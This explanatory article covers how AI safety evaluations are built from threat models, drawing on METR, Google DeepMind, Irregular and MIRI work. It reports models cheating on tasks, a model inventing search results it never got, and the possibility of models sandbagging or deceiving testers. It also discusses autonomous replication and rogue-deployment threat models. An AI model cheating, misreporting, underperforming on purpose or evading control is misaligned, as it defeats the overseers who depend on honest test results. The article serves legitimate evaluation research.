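# Designing AI safety evaluations from explicit threat models

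## What a threat model is and why evaluators began to start from one

An AI safety evaluation is a systematic measurement of what an AI system can do or tends to do. AI companies, nonprofit testers and governments run evaluations to judge how dangerous a system is, and the results inform decisions about whether to release it and how heavily to guard it. Almost anything about a large language model can be measured, so evaluators have to choose what to measure. Since about 2023, a number of them have argued that this choice should start from a threat model, which is a stated account of how harm could come about, covering who or what causes it, by what steps, and with what capabilities. The evaluator then uses that account to decide what to measure, instead of measuring whatever is convenient and working out afterwards what the score means for safety.

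The term "threat model" comes from computer security. *Your Security Plan*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, introduces the idea with a person who wants to keep a house and its contents safe and has to ask what is worth protecting and from whom. If the owner worries about burglars climbing in through a ground-floor window while nobody is home, that worry is a threat model. A risk scenario is a concrete instance of it that specifies the actor, target and period, such as an opportunist from the neighbourhood stealing the jewellery in the bedroom during the two weeks in August when the family is away. An evaluation might consist of paying a locksmith to force the kitchen window and timing the attempt. The owner would learn very little about this threat from testing the chimney, even if that were easy to do.

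In AI, an evaluation protocol from METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, targets one such kind of danger. In this threat model, somebody steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and instructs the model to earn money, rent computers and run more copies of itself, until nobody can easily shut it down. A risk scenario within this threat model might be that a criminal group steals one particular company's model next year and instructs it to defraud bank customers. An evaluation might test whether the model can set up a rented server without help.

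A system's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do. A locksmith is capable of burgling a house but probably has no propensity to. *A Starter Guide For Evals*, from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives the example of a powerful model that could create new pandemic viruses but never would, because its training had aligned it with human intentions. If a model truly lacks a capability, it cannot do harm that requires it, even when someone pushes it to. A test that finds no bad propensity covers only the situations the testers tried, which Apollo describes as a small slice of the possible ones.

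The distinction matters more for AI than for burglary because the attacker may be the AI itself. In computer security the attacker is a person. EFF's *Threat model* advises readers to concentrate on which people might want their data, what they might want from it and how they might get it. Much AI threat modelling also assumes a human attacker, such as a terrorist or a hacker, who uses the model as a tool. But researchers also worry that an AI system might itself cause harm against its developer's wishes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm. It uses "misuse" for cases where the user is the adversary and "misalignment" for cases where the AI is. For misalignment, it borrows the idea of an untrusted insider from computer security.

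When the suspected attacker is the model itself, evaluators cannot assume a motive. Evaluators testing for misuse can safely assume that someone wants to build a bioweapon, so they can concentrate on whether the model would help. Whether a model would act against its developer is an open question, and they need separate evidence to answer it. The model may also interfere with the test. Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions* gives this as a reason to study deception, since a deceptive system could mislead its testers while they were measuring something else, such as its skill at hacking. Some harms have no attacker. Shah and colleagues mention an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

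### A harm, an ability or a curiosity

In *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2024) asked Barnes, METR's founder, how an evaluation differs from existing machine-learning benchmarks. Barnes answered that METR starts from specific threat models and looks for the experiment that gives the most information about them, working backwards from the harm to tasks that a computer can run repeatedly.

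The usual academic benchmark starts from an abstract ability, such as reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and tests it with a fixed set of questions that produce a score. Such benchmarks are cheap to run, allow comparisons between models, and don't depend on anybody's guess about how a disaster would unfold. However, it is hard to infer from a score how much harm a model could do. Barnes gives the example of professional exams. A medical exam predicts fairly well how good a doctor a person will be, but it predicts this much less well for a model, whose strengths and weaknesses differ from a human's. She does not object to measuring abilities. If evaluators knew the one missing skill that keeps today's models harmless, they could conveniently watch only for that. But she argues that nobody yet knows which skill it is, so she would rather start with realistic harmful activities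 and see whether they reduce to something simpler.

An evaluator can also begin from curiosity about a model. Apollo's January 2024 starter guide gives beginners the recipe "Just measure something and iterate", which has no step for stating a harm. The beginner picks a quantity that seems interesting, experiments with a model to find a rough way to measure it, makes the procedure more formal, looks for weaknesses, and repeats until the evaluation is sound.

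The recipe is one of two starting points the guide suggests for beginners (the other is to learn general skills first), not Apollo's view of how the field should choose its tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who led the writing, recommends it because it teaches people quickly and shows them whether they like the work. The guide also warns that the most important safety evidence may come from a few experiments that address exactly the right question, perhaps after months of thought. Apollo went further at about the same time. Its comment to the US standards agency NIST listed six stages of an evaluation, starting with defining the threat model. Apollo argued that evaluators who skip this step risk measuring the wrong property and drawing the wrong conclusions. It wanted outside experts to criticise the threat model before anyone built the test, and evaluators to interpret the results in light of it.

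Even so, the comment calls for a clear definition of "the behavior of interest" and an account of how that behaviour could lead to harm. Apollo had already chosen to study deception. Its pages support adding a threat model to a behaviour already chosen for study, which is less demanding than using the threat model to choose the behaviour.

### From a talk in 2023 to company policy

Barnes had made the stronger argument in a talk in 2023, when she led ARC Evals, the project that became METR. She reasoned that probably nobody would build an AI system intending it to cause a catastrophe. A developer would either wrongly think its system was safe, or know the risk and press on because it expected a rival to do something worse. A test that could recognise a dangerous model would help in both cases. It would correct the mistaken developer, and it would let rivals make a definite agreement, such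 as "if a model reaches this point, we take these precautions before going on". So for each generation of models, her team planned to describe the most plausible path to catastrophe, work out what properties a model would need to follow it, and turn those properties into a concrete threshold below which a model could not follow that path.

The first threshold Barnes's team worked on was autonomous replication, which a model would reach if someone could get it, with some extra training, to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown on the open internet. Many of the threat models the team had considered included that stage, and it seemed likely to arrive before some others, such as rapid self-improvement. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then one of the most capable public models, was far from the threshold. In one trial, it had to improve the program that gave it its tools. A copy of the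 model searched a file, got a blank result and wrote a summary of matches that did not exist. Barnes acknowledged that the threshold would miss some dangerous models, such as one that could help design a bioweapon but could not operate a computer on its own. The team paid little attention to propensity at that date because it thought current models were safe due to their incapability, not their refusals.

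METR's March 2024 protocol opens by stating which threats it targets and which it would not catch, such as weapons advice and deepfakes. A company also needs threat modelling to decide what a score permits. It has to set a tolerance for risk, estimate how likely an agent with that score is to cause a catastrophe, and allow for how much better the model might become with further work. METR conceded that it had no general mapping from scores to precautions that it felt able to defend, only one very conservative bound.

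By April 2025 Google DeepMind had made threat modelling an established part of its plans against misuse. As Shah and colleagues describe it, threat modellers characterise the possible attackers and their motives and assess what a frontier model would add to the means those attackers already have. From this they derive a capability threshold, a level of measured ability, fixed in advance, at which the company treats the threat as real. Thresholds should be "decision relevant", meaning that a model which reaches one needs extra safeguards before the company can safely hold or deploy it. Evaluations then test how close a model is to the threshold. One of Shah and colleagues' examples is a model that can help an amateur build a bioweapon in a way that "meaningfully" increases the person's ability to do severe harm. They say that defining "meaningfully", and deciding which weapons count, takes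 "an enormous amount of threat modeling". They would also use capability tests against misalignment, to argue that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried, but they expect that argument to stop working before long.

Similar language has entered other companies' rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that requires a "compelling case" that the company has mapped the most likely and consequential threat models for each threshold and tested every substantial one. The assessment gives the framework 25 percent for how precisely it defines its method, partly because the framework doesn't explain how to make such a case.

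METR has widened its use of threat models beyond capabilities. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) starts from a single harm, a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It then sorts the evidence about agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI into means, motive and opportunity. The threat model determines which evidence is relevant, and test scores are only part of that evidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists benchmark results alongside real incidents of misbehaviour and details of how the companies monitor their agents, and adds that METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks.

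### The case for starting from threats

An evaluation is worth running if some result would change what somebody does. *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, therefore starts with the decision and defines the threat model second. A lab may want to know whether a model is safe enough to deploy, while a regulator may want to know whether it needs stricter access controls, and this difference affects every later choice in the design. The threat model connects the decision to the score. Barnes (2024), in *METR Updates & Research Directions*, wanted that connection to be numerical, with a score that rises as models become more dangerous and whose absolute value shows when a developer needs precautions. She also considered the error of overestimating danger, in which models turn out to be very good at only one narrow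 thing and developers pay for expensive safeguards they did not need.

Threat models also help evaluators decide where to put their effort. Nobody can guard against every trick, as EFF tells people who want to protect their data, and there are few evaluators. Barnes said in the same 2024 talk that METR was short of talent and did not cover bioweapons or persuasion, and she warned other groups against assuming that METR was handling everything. Shah and colleagues prioritize risks whose underlying capabilities they can already foresee, and defer those specific to superintelligence. Starting from threats focuses limited effort on plausible harms, but dangers that nobody has listed get no attention.

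Evaluations do not always target a harm directly. METR's main target in 2024 was the ability of models to do AI research, which is not in itself a harm. Barnes told Filan that calling it a threat model was, strictly, a "type error". But a model that sped up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner, so a test for this ability serves as an early warning.

Her most interesting argument is that tests that are easy to build can make models look more capable than they are. Researchers who want a dataset quickly choose questions that hired workers can label fast, or material that they can copy from the internet, and models tend to master these first. The resulting benchmark selects against whatever is hard for models, so they get top marks on it while still failing at the real task, and anyone who trusts the benchmark becomes alarmed too early. Working back from a harm makes it harder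 to mistake a convenient test for an important one, because the designer has to explain how the task relates to the harm.

Barnes offers this as a lesson from experience, and she would like someone to test it by building one set of tasks for one threat model and another set for a different one, then checking how closely models' scores on the two agree. If they agree almost perfectly, both sets may be measuring the same basic competence, whether a model can "put one foot in front of the other", in which case tailoring the tasks to a threat model added little. That result would make the case for using threat models to write tasks much weaker, but they could still be useful for guiding decisions.

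Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, is more doubtful about safety evaluations. He suspects that much of the work on them happens because people feel they must do something, and evaluations are something they can do. He judges a proposed evaluation by whether it can measure a capability rigorously, whether the result is informative across a wide range of ability and not just around a single pass mark, whether the capability is clearly worrying, and whether the result would motivate a useful response. He often sees proposals that fail all four tests.

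Starting from a threat fits two of these criteria, clear worry and useful response, but it makes rigour harder. The further an evaluation moves from a model's behaviour in a laboratory towards its effects on the world, the more arbitrary choices the evaluator has to make, and each one is another chance to reach the answer the evaluator wanted. A long account of how harm happens involves many such choices. Ngo also thinks that tests of automated AI research worry only people who already believe in catastrophic risk from AI, which would count against METR's main target. One reply to him was that many people dismiss the risk because it sounds like science fiction, and that it will sound less so once AI systems are visibly doing AI research.

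His deepest doubt is whether evaluations will lead people to act. He expects model releases, demonstrations and near-disasters to move them more, and thinks that when nobody knows how to respond to a result, working that out is often more valuable than building the test. Developers have since done better than he feared in one respect. According to METR, many have adopted policies based on scaling their safeguards to measured capabilities. But when someone asked Barnes in October 2024 what METR would do if a model reached a frightening score, she said it would mostly run more evaluations and alert the government agencies with a legal right to know. METR worked under nondisclosure agreements and had no authority to warn anyone else. It no longer needed the companies' approval to publish its 2026 risk report, though any company could have withdrawn silently before agreeing to the release of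 its private information.

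## How a threat model is turned into a test

Evaluators cannot safely reproduce most of the harms that worry them. For example, they cannot let a model attack a real power station to see whether it succeeds. They therefore use proxy tasks, which are safe, repeatable tasks that stand in for steps of the harm. Shah and colleagues want proxy tasks to give strong evidence of what a model can do, but such tasks are hard to find.

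### From a story of harm to a short task

In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, from July 2024, Barnes described this work to Filan as building a chain that starts with a story of how something very bad might happen. The evaluator works out what the model would have to do for the story to happen, then turns one of those activities into a task that a computer can run repeatedly. The most realistic version might take several weeks and cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in computing. The evaluator then works down to a larger number of shorter, cheaper tasks, and ideally to simple questions about the hardest steps, such as whether a model can recognise the right next move.

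Her example was autonomous replication. A model that copies itself needs computers to run on, and if the government is trying to cut it off, one activity might be finding criminal groups that will rent it servers. METR can't have a model deal with real criminals, so the coded task can only be an analogy.

Each step in turning a threat model into a test loses some realism. The step from threat story to activities is largely guesswork, and a well-built task cannot correct a wrong guess. METR says that at this step it does not know how autonomous agents could cause harm, what capabilities the various activities need, or how the world would respond to an attack.

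Legal and practical limits affect how an activity can be turned into a runnable task. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from computer security. A tester wants to know whether a model can discover unknown flaws in software, and gives it a program that contains a known one. The model may remember the flaw from its training data or look it up online. Cutting off internet access prevents the lookup, but real attackers have that access. Tests in biology and persuasion are harder still, because laboratory work and studies with human subjects are slow and expensive, and a tester can't reset them and start again.

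Shortening a task usually makes it easier for the model. METR (2026) acknowledges that its tasks tend to have clear goals and need no prior knowledge of a project, whereas real work is often vague and depends on context. Its tasks also involve no collaboration, unlike most projects that take people months. A computer can grade the tasks, and developers can train models on anything a computer can grade. To avoid any overestimate of models' abilities, METR would have to build more realistic exercises than the developers' own.

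The last link, from short tasks to questions about single decisions, could provide evidence of safety. If a model could not learn to recognise a promising strategy even after training on many examples, a tester could be fairly confident that it would fail at tasks that depend on doing so. But Barnes said that models given a reasonably large set of examples usually learn to answer about as well as humans, and in those cases evaluators have no evidence of an upper limit on the model's ability.

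Some errors make models look weaker than they are. Barnes recalled a research engineer from Anthropic who scored zero on one task after spending the whole time on an ambitious method that didn't work. A model could fail in the same way. A task that worked on a researcher's laptop may also be impossible from a data centre, because a website takes the visitor for a bot. GPT-4 was bad at using web pages, so when METR tested it, a person acted as the browser, describing pages and clicking buttons on request. METR expected proper tools soon and didn't want every task to fail for the same reason.

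Since the errors run in both directions, an evaluator can't correct for them with a fixed discount. Barnes proposes that evaluators do elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability, on one set of tasks and then measure the model on another. Ideally, the two sets would differ about as much as the test differs from the real world, so that any drop in performance between them would hint at the drop to expect in the real world. Evaluators still have to judge how much the test differs from the real world.

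### Deciding what to leave out

Gekker and colleagues at Pattern Labs (now Irregular) put four steps before writing any tasks. The evaluator identifies the decision the test will inform, specifies the threat model and risk scenarios, derives the critical capabilities, and sets a threshold for each. In their running example, a decision-maker must choose whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and fears it could help software developers with no security expertise attack critical infrastructure.

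The decision-maker cares only about the next year and about one state, so the test can leave out nuclear scenarios if that state has no nuclear plants. Experts will interpret the results, so the test doesn't have to produce an automatic verdict. The decision-maker is also worried only about insiders, meaning developers who already work at the infrastructure, which narrows the test much further. An insider can program, knows the site and is probably already on its network. Testers therefore don't need to measure general programming, basic knowledge of the infrastructure or the ability to research a target from outside, though that last ability might have been essential if the worry had been about outsiders.

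From the remaining capabilities, Gekker and colleagues would choose those that make a critical difference to the attacker. These are usually abilities that the attacker lacks and cannot proceed without, that cover the hardest part of the work, or that let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. For the insider, they choose the ability to move from one machine to others inside the network while still running malicious code.

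The threshold comes from the same scenario. Code that basic security software would stop is unlikely to do damage on a monitored network, so the example sets the threshold at code that spreads through the network and causes damage 10 percent of the time. Evaluators can test the code against the security products that the state's certification rules require.

Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be reasonably convenient to measure and to correspond strongly to the threat, with a stated reason why a model that reaches it makes the harm more likely. They also want it to be easy to resolve, meaning that experts will agree on whether a model has crossed it. They call this crucial because disagreement about the threshold is much less harmful during the design than after the results are in. Their own example, an attack success rate of 10 percent, can be checked by experts, but its link to the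 threat is less clear because they don't explain why the danger starts there instead of at 1 or 50 percent. The figure is only a working assumption in an illustration, and they leave experimental tests of their guidelines to future work.

A threshold also needs a margin, since nobody can run evaluations constantly and a model may improve between them. Shah and colleagues explain that developers usually set a pass mark short of the real threshold and express the distance in months or in "effective compute", a measure of how much training a model has had, adjusted for improvements in method. Barnes has suggested building the margin into the task by giving the model hints or breaking the task into parts. The tester then treats the gap between succeeding with help and succeeding without it as the margin.

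### METR's autonomy protocol in numbers

METR's March 2024 protocol turned a threat model, in which an AI system does harm without humans being the bottleneck, into a score. METR wanted a test that a small team could complete in about a month with a budget of a few million dollars.

The protocol sorts tasks by how long they take a person with the relevant expertise. A task at level L takes between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes, so each level covers tasks four times as long as the one before. The right-hand column below gives the success rates of a hypothetical model from METR's example.

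| Level | Human time (rounded) | Example of a task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Answer a very quick research question | 1 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | Fix a small bug | 0.94 |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | Fix problems with a Linux server | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | Make a phishing site with a plausible domain, login page and email | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | Replicate a machine-learning paper | 0.1 |
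| 5 | 16–64 hours | Find possible duplicate transactions in payment data | 0 |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | Write a worm that turns a network into a botnet | 0 |

The evaluator runs each task several times, averages the results for each task, and then averages the task scores within each level. Adding the level averages gives a total, also called L, which here is 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.34. The protocol converts this total into a time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. In this version, the horizon is the point at which failures on shorter tasks balance successes on longer ones. The horizon in hours is H = 4^L / 60. Since 4^3.34 is about 102 minutes, the hypothetical model has a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

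A model that completed every task up to a certain level and none above it would have a horizon equal to the longest task it could do. Each additional half point in the total doubles the horizon. If the model in the table improved from 0.1 to 0.6 on the day-long tasks, its horizon would rise to 3.4 hours. A single result can therefore change the score a lot at the top, where METR had only one or two tasks in the last two levels. Solving the only task at a level would quadruple the horizon. METR also warns about unusual profiles, such as a model that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks lasting several minutes and 20 percent of month-long ones. Its horizon would be 2.8 hours, which METR says evaluators should assume is misleading.

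The threat model helps to justify the use of averages. METR's tasks are mostly routine ones that a model would have to do reliably, one after another, to gather resources and become hard to shut down. A model with a 10 percent success rate has practically no chance of completing two dozen tasks in a row, and even at 90 percent the chance is only about 8 percent. For building a bioweapon, where one success among many attempts may be enough, METR would score differently and give the model perhaps ten times the budget. The insider in Gekker and colleagues' example also needs only one success, so a 10 percent success rate is enough to cross the threshold.

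METR hoped that the score would be "evenly-spaced", with each step representing a similar increase in dangerous capability, so that developers could forecast when they would need precautions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure is evenly spaced in this way, because a small step in a benchmark score can reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse. METR concedes that human hours are "not a great metric" of either difficulty for models or risk, and it had not checked by experiment that its score rises smoothly as models grow.

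METR's one firm recommendation, which was provisional, concerns models with a horizon below one hour. METR thinks it unlikely that keeping such a model's weights, using it internally, deploying it or building a successor with up to four times the effective compute would carry more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe. A model that completed every task in the first three levels and none of the longer ones would score 64 minutes, just above the one-hour threshold. The 0.1 percent figure fits an illustrative risk budget in which a developer accepts less than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over its lifetime, and so may have to keep the risk from the next few scale-ups below 0.1 percent. METR does not advocate this budget and notes that most industries tolerate far less risk.

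The link between one hour and 0.1 percent is a judgement, not a calculation. It seems reasonable to judge that a model which struggles with an hour of ordinary computer work is very unlikely to sustain itself against opposition. But the bound works in only one direction, since METR did not say that a model above an hour is dangerous. Models have since far exceeded an hour. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Those horizons come from a curve fitted to each model's successes and failures, not from summed levels, so the two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is too large for that to matter. METR had expected that the right response to a worrying score would often be to pause and build more targeted tests. It also foresaw that developers would then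 be under intense pressure to design those tests to give the answer they wanted.

A score below an hour would not rule out the dangers that the protocol excludes. These include weapons advice, deepfakes, novel weapons that a model could make possible through superhuman skill in one narrow science, and social harms such as stereotyping and moral stagnation. The tests could also miss some autonomous systems, such as one that was extraordinarily persuasive but poor with computers. METR put this set of tests first because it expected the earliest dangerous autonomous models to be quite general.

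### Did the threat model choose the tasks?

METR's *Resources*, the page that accompanied the protocol, describes the tasks as "not that closely tied to particular threat models". They measure something more like the ability to do engineering and research autonomously at a professional level. The list includes tasks involving phishing and botnets, but also board games and payment records. The threat model had more influence on the rest of the protocol: the emphasis on working without help, the averaging, and the list of exclusions.

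Money may explain part of this. In *Bounty*, METR offered outsiders a base price per task of three times the cost of having a human do it, so a task that takes ten hours for an engineer earning $100 an hour would earn $3,000. Tasks could also earn a bonus for relevance to a threat model, diversity or ease of setup. This is a sensible way to collect long, hard tasks quickly, but it makes relevance to a threat model one desirable feature among several.

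In its 2026 risk report, METR followed its threat model by asking separately whether AI agents inside companies could start a rogue deployment and whether they could make one robust against security measures. It found that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, a difference that a single autonomy score would not have shown.

Whether the loose fit matters depends on whether tasks tailored to different threats measure different things, a question Barnes left open. Some evidence suggests that they often don't. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories, which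 suggests that subject matter makes a fairly small difference. However, Epoch warns that almost any benchmark will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one, which pushes the correlations up.

Whether general tasks can substitute for ones tailored to a threat model also depends on why scores on different benchmarks agree. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one general dimension accounts for about half of the variation in scores. This could reflect a single underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may be training many unrelated abilities in parallel because customers want them all. Epoch sees a little evidence for the second explanation in Anthropic's Claude models, which were unusually good at agentic tasks but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If that explanation is right, general tasks can stand in for tailored ones only while developers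 keep improving everything together, and a developer that concentrated on one dangerous skill could improve it without a matching rise in general scores.

Test results agree much less when the tests measure how models behave as well as what they can do. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared three agent safety benchmarks that test whether models carry out harmful requests, resist instructions planted by an attacker and recognise unsafe behaviour. The median correlation between benchmarks across 18 models was only 0.22. An apparent trade-off between two of the measures among seven models (a correlation of −0.64) disappeared with 18 models, which shows that small samples can mislead. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) split misuse into what a model knows, how well its refusals hold and how usable its answers are once it complies, and found correlations of 0.33 to 0.56 across 12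 models.

Even if scores on two tests were perfectly correlated, one test could not substitute for the other, because whether a model crosses a threshold depends on how capable it is, not on how it ranks against other models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes, while those for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter. Horizons in both groups were growing at similar rates. An evaluator who used the software score to judge a threat that depends on operating websites would have got the trend about right but concluded roughly two years too early that models had reached the threshold. METR left benchmarks of dangerous capabilities, including exploiting software flaws and carrying out laboratory protocols, to future experiments.

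## What a test result shows about the threat

For some years, AI companies justified releasing their models partly by what the models could not do. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from around the start of 2025, describes their reasoning that if a model does badly on a biology quiz, it seems unlikely to help anyone make a bioweapon.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what must be true before evaluators can conclude from a model's failure at a proxy task that it cannot cause a given harm. First, the evaluators must have considered every relevant threat, including any that a model could find but they could not. Success at the proxy task must also be necessary for causing the harm. Finally, elicitation must have been good enough that a failure reflects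 the model's limits rather than the testers'.

A proxy task can closely resemble part of the harm and still be a poor test of safety, because there may be a route to the harm that avoids that part. Similarly, if a locksmith fails to force a kitchen window, the owner can conclude that burglars will fail to get in only if they have to use that window.

### Human attackers and autonomous systems

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could in principle justify their proxy tasks when the worry is human misuse. They would need to understand the possible routes to the harm as well as the attackers do, which takes a lot of expertise but is a definite goal. An AI system acting on its own, however, may take a route that no person would think of. Their second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), gives the example of a language model that is also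 trained on genetic data and notices biological threats that humans miss. Such a model might fail tasks modelled on a human attacker's work and still be dangerous.

How much ability evaluators must elicit from a model depends on the threat. To rule out misuse, they only have to get more out of the model than attackers would. They can give themselves an advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by training the model further on the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access. That advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the weights. For an autonomous system, evaluators have to match what the model can get out of itself, and the model might underperform on purpose. Further training can counter this if humans can supply examples of the right answers, but not if no human has the ability being tested.

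Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. Their best evidence comes from a computer security benchmark on which an early result greatly understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do. The model at first exploited only 5 percent of the software flaws of one common type. After other researchers gave it better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

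This shows that a single low score is weak evidence, but enough testing may still show that a dangerous ability is unlikely. Evaluators can vary the tools, raise the budget and see whether the score keeps climbing. The claim that a dangerous model must be able to do the proxy tasks is also easier to defend when those tasks are very general, as they were for METR's one-hour bound. Barnett and Thiergart are right that this is not proof, and they do not think current practice is adequate even for misuse. They consider it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats or fail to bring out a model's full ability.

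### Test scores and real work

A randomised trial METR ran in early 2025 offers some evidence on how well test scores predict performance outside the test. Models at the time could complete about half of the hour-long software tasks in METR's tests. In the trial, experienced open-source programmers worked on their own projects, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. METR reports that tasks took 19 percent longer with the tools, although the programmers believed AI was speeding them up. METR also had an AI agent attempt a small set of the real tasks from the trial. Its code often passed all the automatic checks but very rarely passed human review.

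In this setting, the proxy tasks made models look more useful than they were. That supports treating a score as a rough ceiling on real performance. It does not show that any particular harm requires the ability to do the proxy tasks, because the trial examined what happens when models do well on tests, and the safety inference concerns models that do badly. The trial also covered only one kind of work, with tools that soon became outdated.

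In biology, models improved so quickly on written tests that low scores soon stopped being reassuring. Lab-Bench, a test of practical biological knowledge, came out in July 2024. By September, according to Transformer, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 percent on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79 percent for human experts with internet access. The score did not show that the model could help someone make a weapon, because correcting written instructions is different from carrying them out. But OpenAI, which used the test, could no longer cite failure on it as a sign of safety.

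### METR's case that two OpenAI models were low-risk

In its reports on GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), METR was unusually careful in inferring low risk from a model's inability to carry out a threat. It considered two threat models. The first was AI speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise causing a rapid increase in capabilities. The second was autonomous replication, the threat Barnes's team had started with in 2023. METR reasoned that if models could do neither, the risk of an AI takeover was probably low, though there might be routes it had not covered.

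The main measurement was the time horizon at a 50 percent success rate. METR calculated it from 170 software tasks with the curve-fitting method of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), not with the 2024 protocol's sum of levels. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Its horizon at an 80 percent success rate was about half an hour.

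Because both threats could arise inside a company before it released anything, METR also had to consider models that did not yet exist. It estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models were growing, allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had a similar model internally 60 days earlier, and took a figure near the top of the resulting range. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR expected most reasonable versions of the calculation to give less than 20 hours, which it thought was too low for either threat.

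If checking and correcting an AI's code takes more than a tenth of the time a programmer would need to write it, a programmer who checks everything cannot work ten times faster, even if the AI writes instantly. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require AI to do nearly all the engineering with little supervision. METR did not expect models that failed half of their 20-hour tasks to be reliable enough for that. To survive on its own, a model would also have to carry out complicated operations while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it.

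METR's other reason was that models had generally done worse in messy real situations than on its tests. Some could solve hard programming tasks that took people an hour, yet made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR therefore treated test scores as rough upper estimates of real ability. Barnett and Thiergart warn that tests could instead underestimate ability, because a model may find approaches in the real world that no tester tried. METR based its view on observation, but only of past models, and it had been making forecasts of this kind for about eight months. It said that a breakthrough in methods or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend.

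METR checked extensively whether it had elicited the model's full ability. Beyond a certain point, a larger computing budget improved GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's performance only modestly, and the model seemed to perform worse with OpenAI's own supporting software than with METR's. METR also looked for cheating, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. It found 14 real cases in 385 runs and marked them as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Also removing seven faulty tasks would have raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, still far below 20 hours.

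METR had less evidence on whether the model was underperforming on purpose. It reviewed 81 records of the model's reasoning with the help of an automatic monitor and found no sign of this. In an earlier trial, the monitor had caught 79 percent of artificial examples. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances, including that training had not given the model an incentive to hide its reasoning. It did not verify these assurances.

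The low-risk conclusion was reasonable mainly because the measured ability was so far below the level of concern that fairly large errors would not have mattered. But METR's worst-case forecast was already near the limit of what its tests could have confirmed. To estimate that limit, METR combined the best result any model had achieved on each task. This hypothetical model had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15.5 without the faulty tasks, and METR considered both figures biased upward.

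### Does the argument from inability still hold?

By June 2026, tests alone could no longer support the argument. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not get the quick upper bound on the model's abilities that it had hoped for. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR tested had solved. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the existing trend, which the results fitted, and on having seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success in open-ended research. METR said a more confident judgement would require more time, tests and information from Anthropic.

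Later that month, cheating made the time horizon almost meaningless for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more of it than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depends on what an evaluator does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
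| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

When a model cheats on a long task, evaluators can't tell whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, while counting it as a success may overstate it. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting estimates robust. It instead based its conclusion that the model would not enable fully automated AI research on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI.

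METR's later assessments of Anthropic's models relied more on information from the company. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) ran only a few tests itself and drew mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model described METR's findings as consistent with the company's own low rating for risk from automated AI research. That agreement gives the rating some support, since METR could have objected, but it isn't independent confirmation because most of the evidence came from Anthropic.

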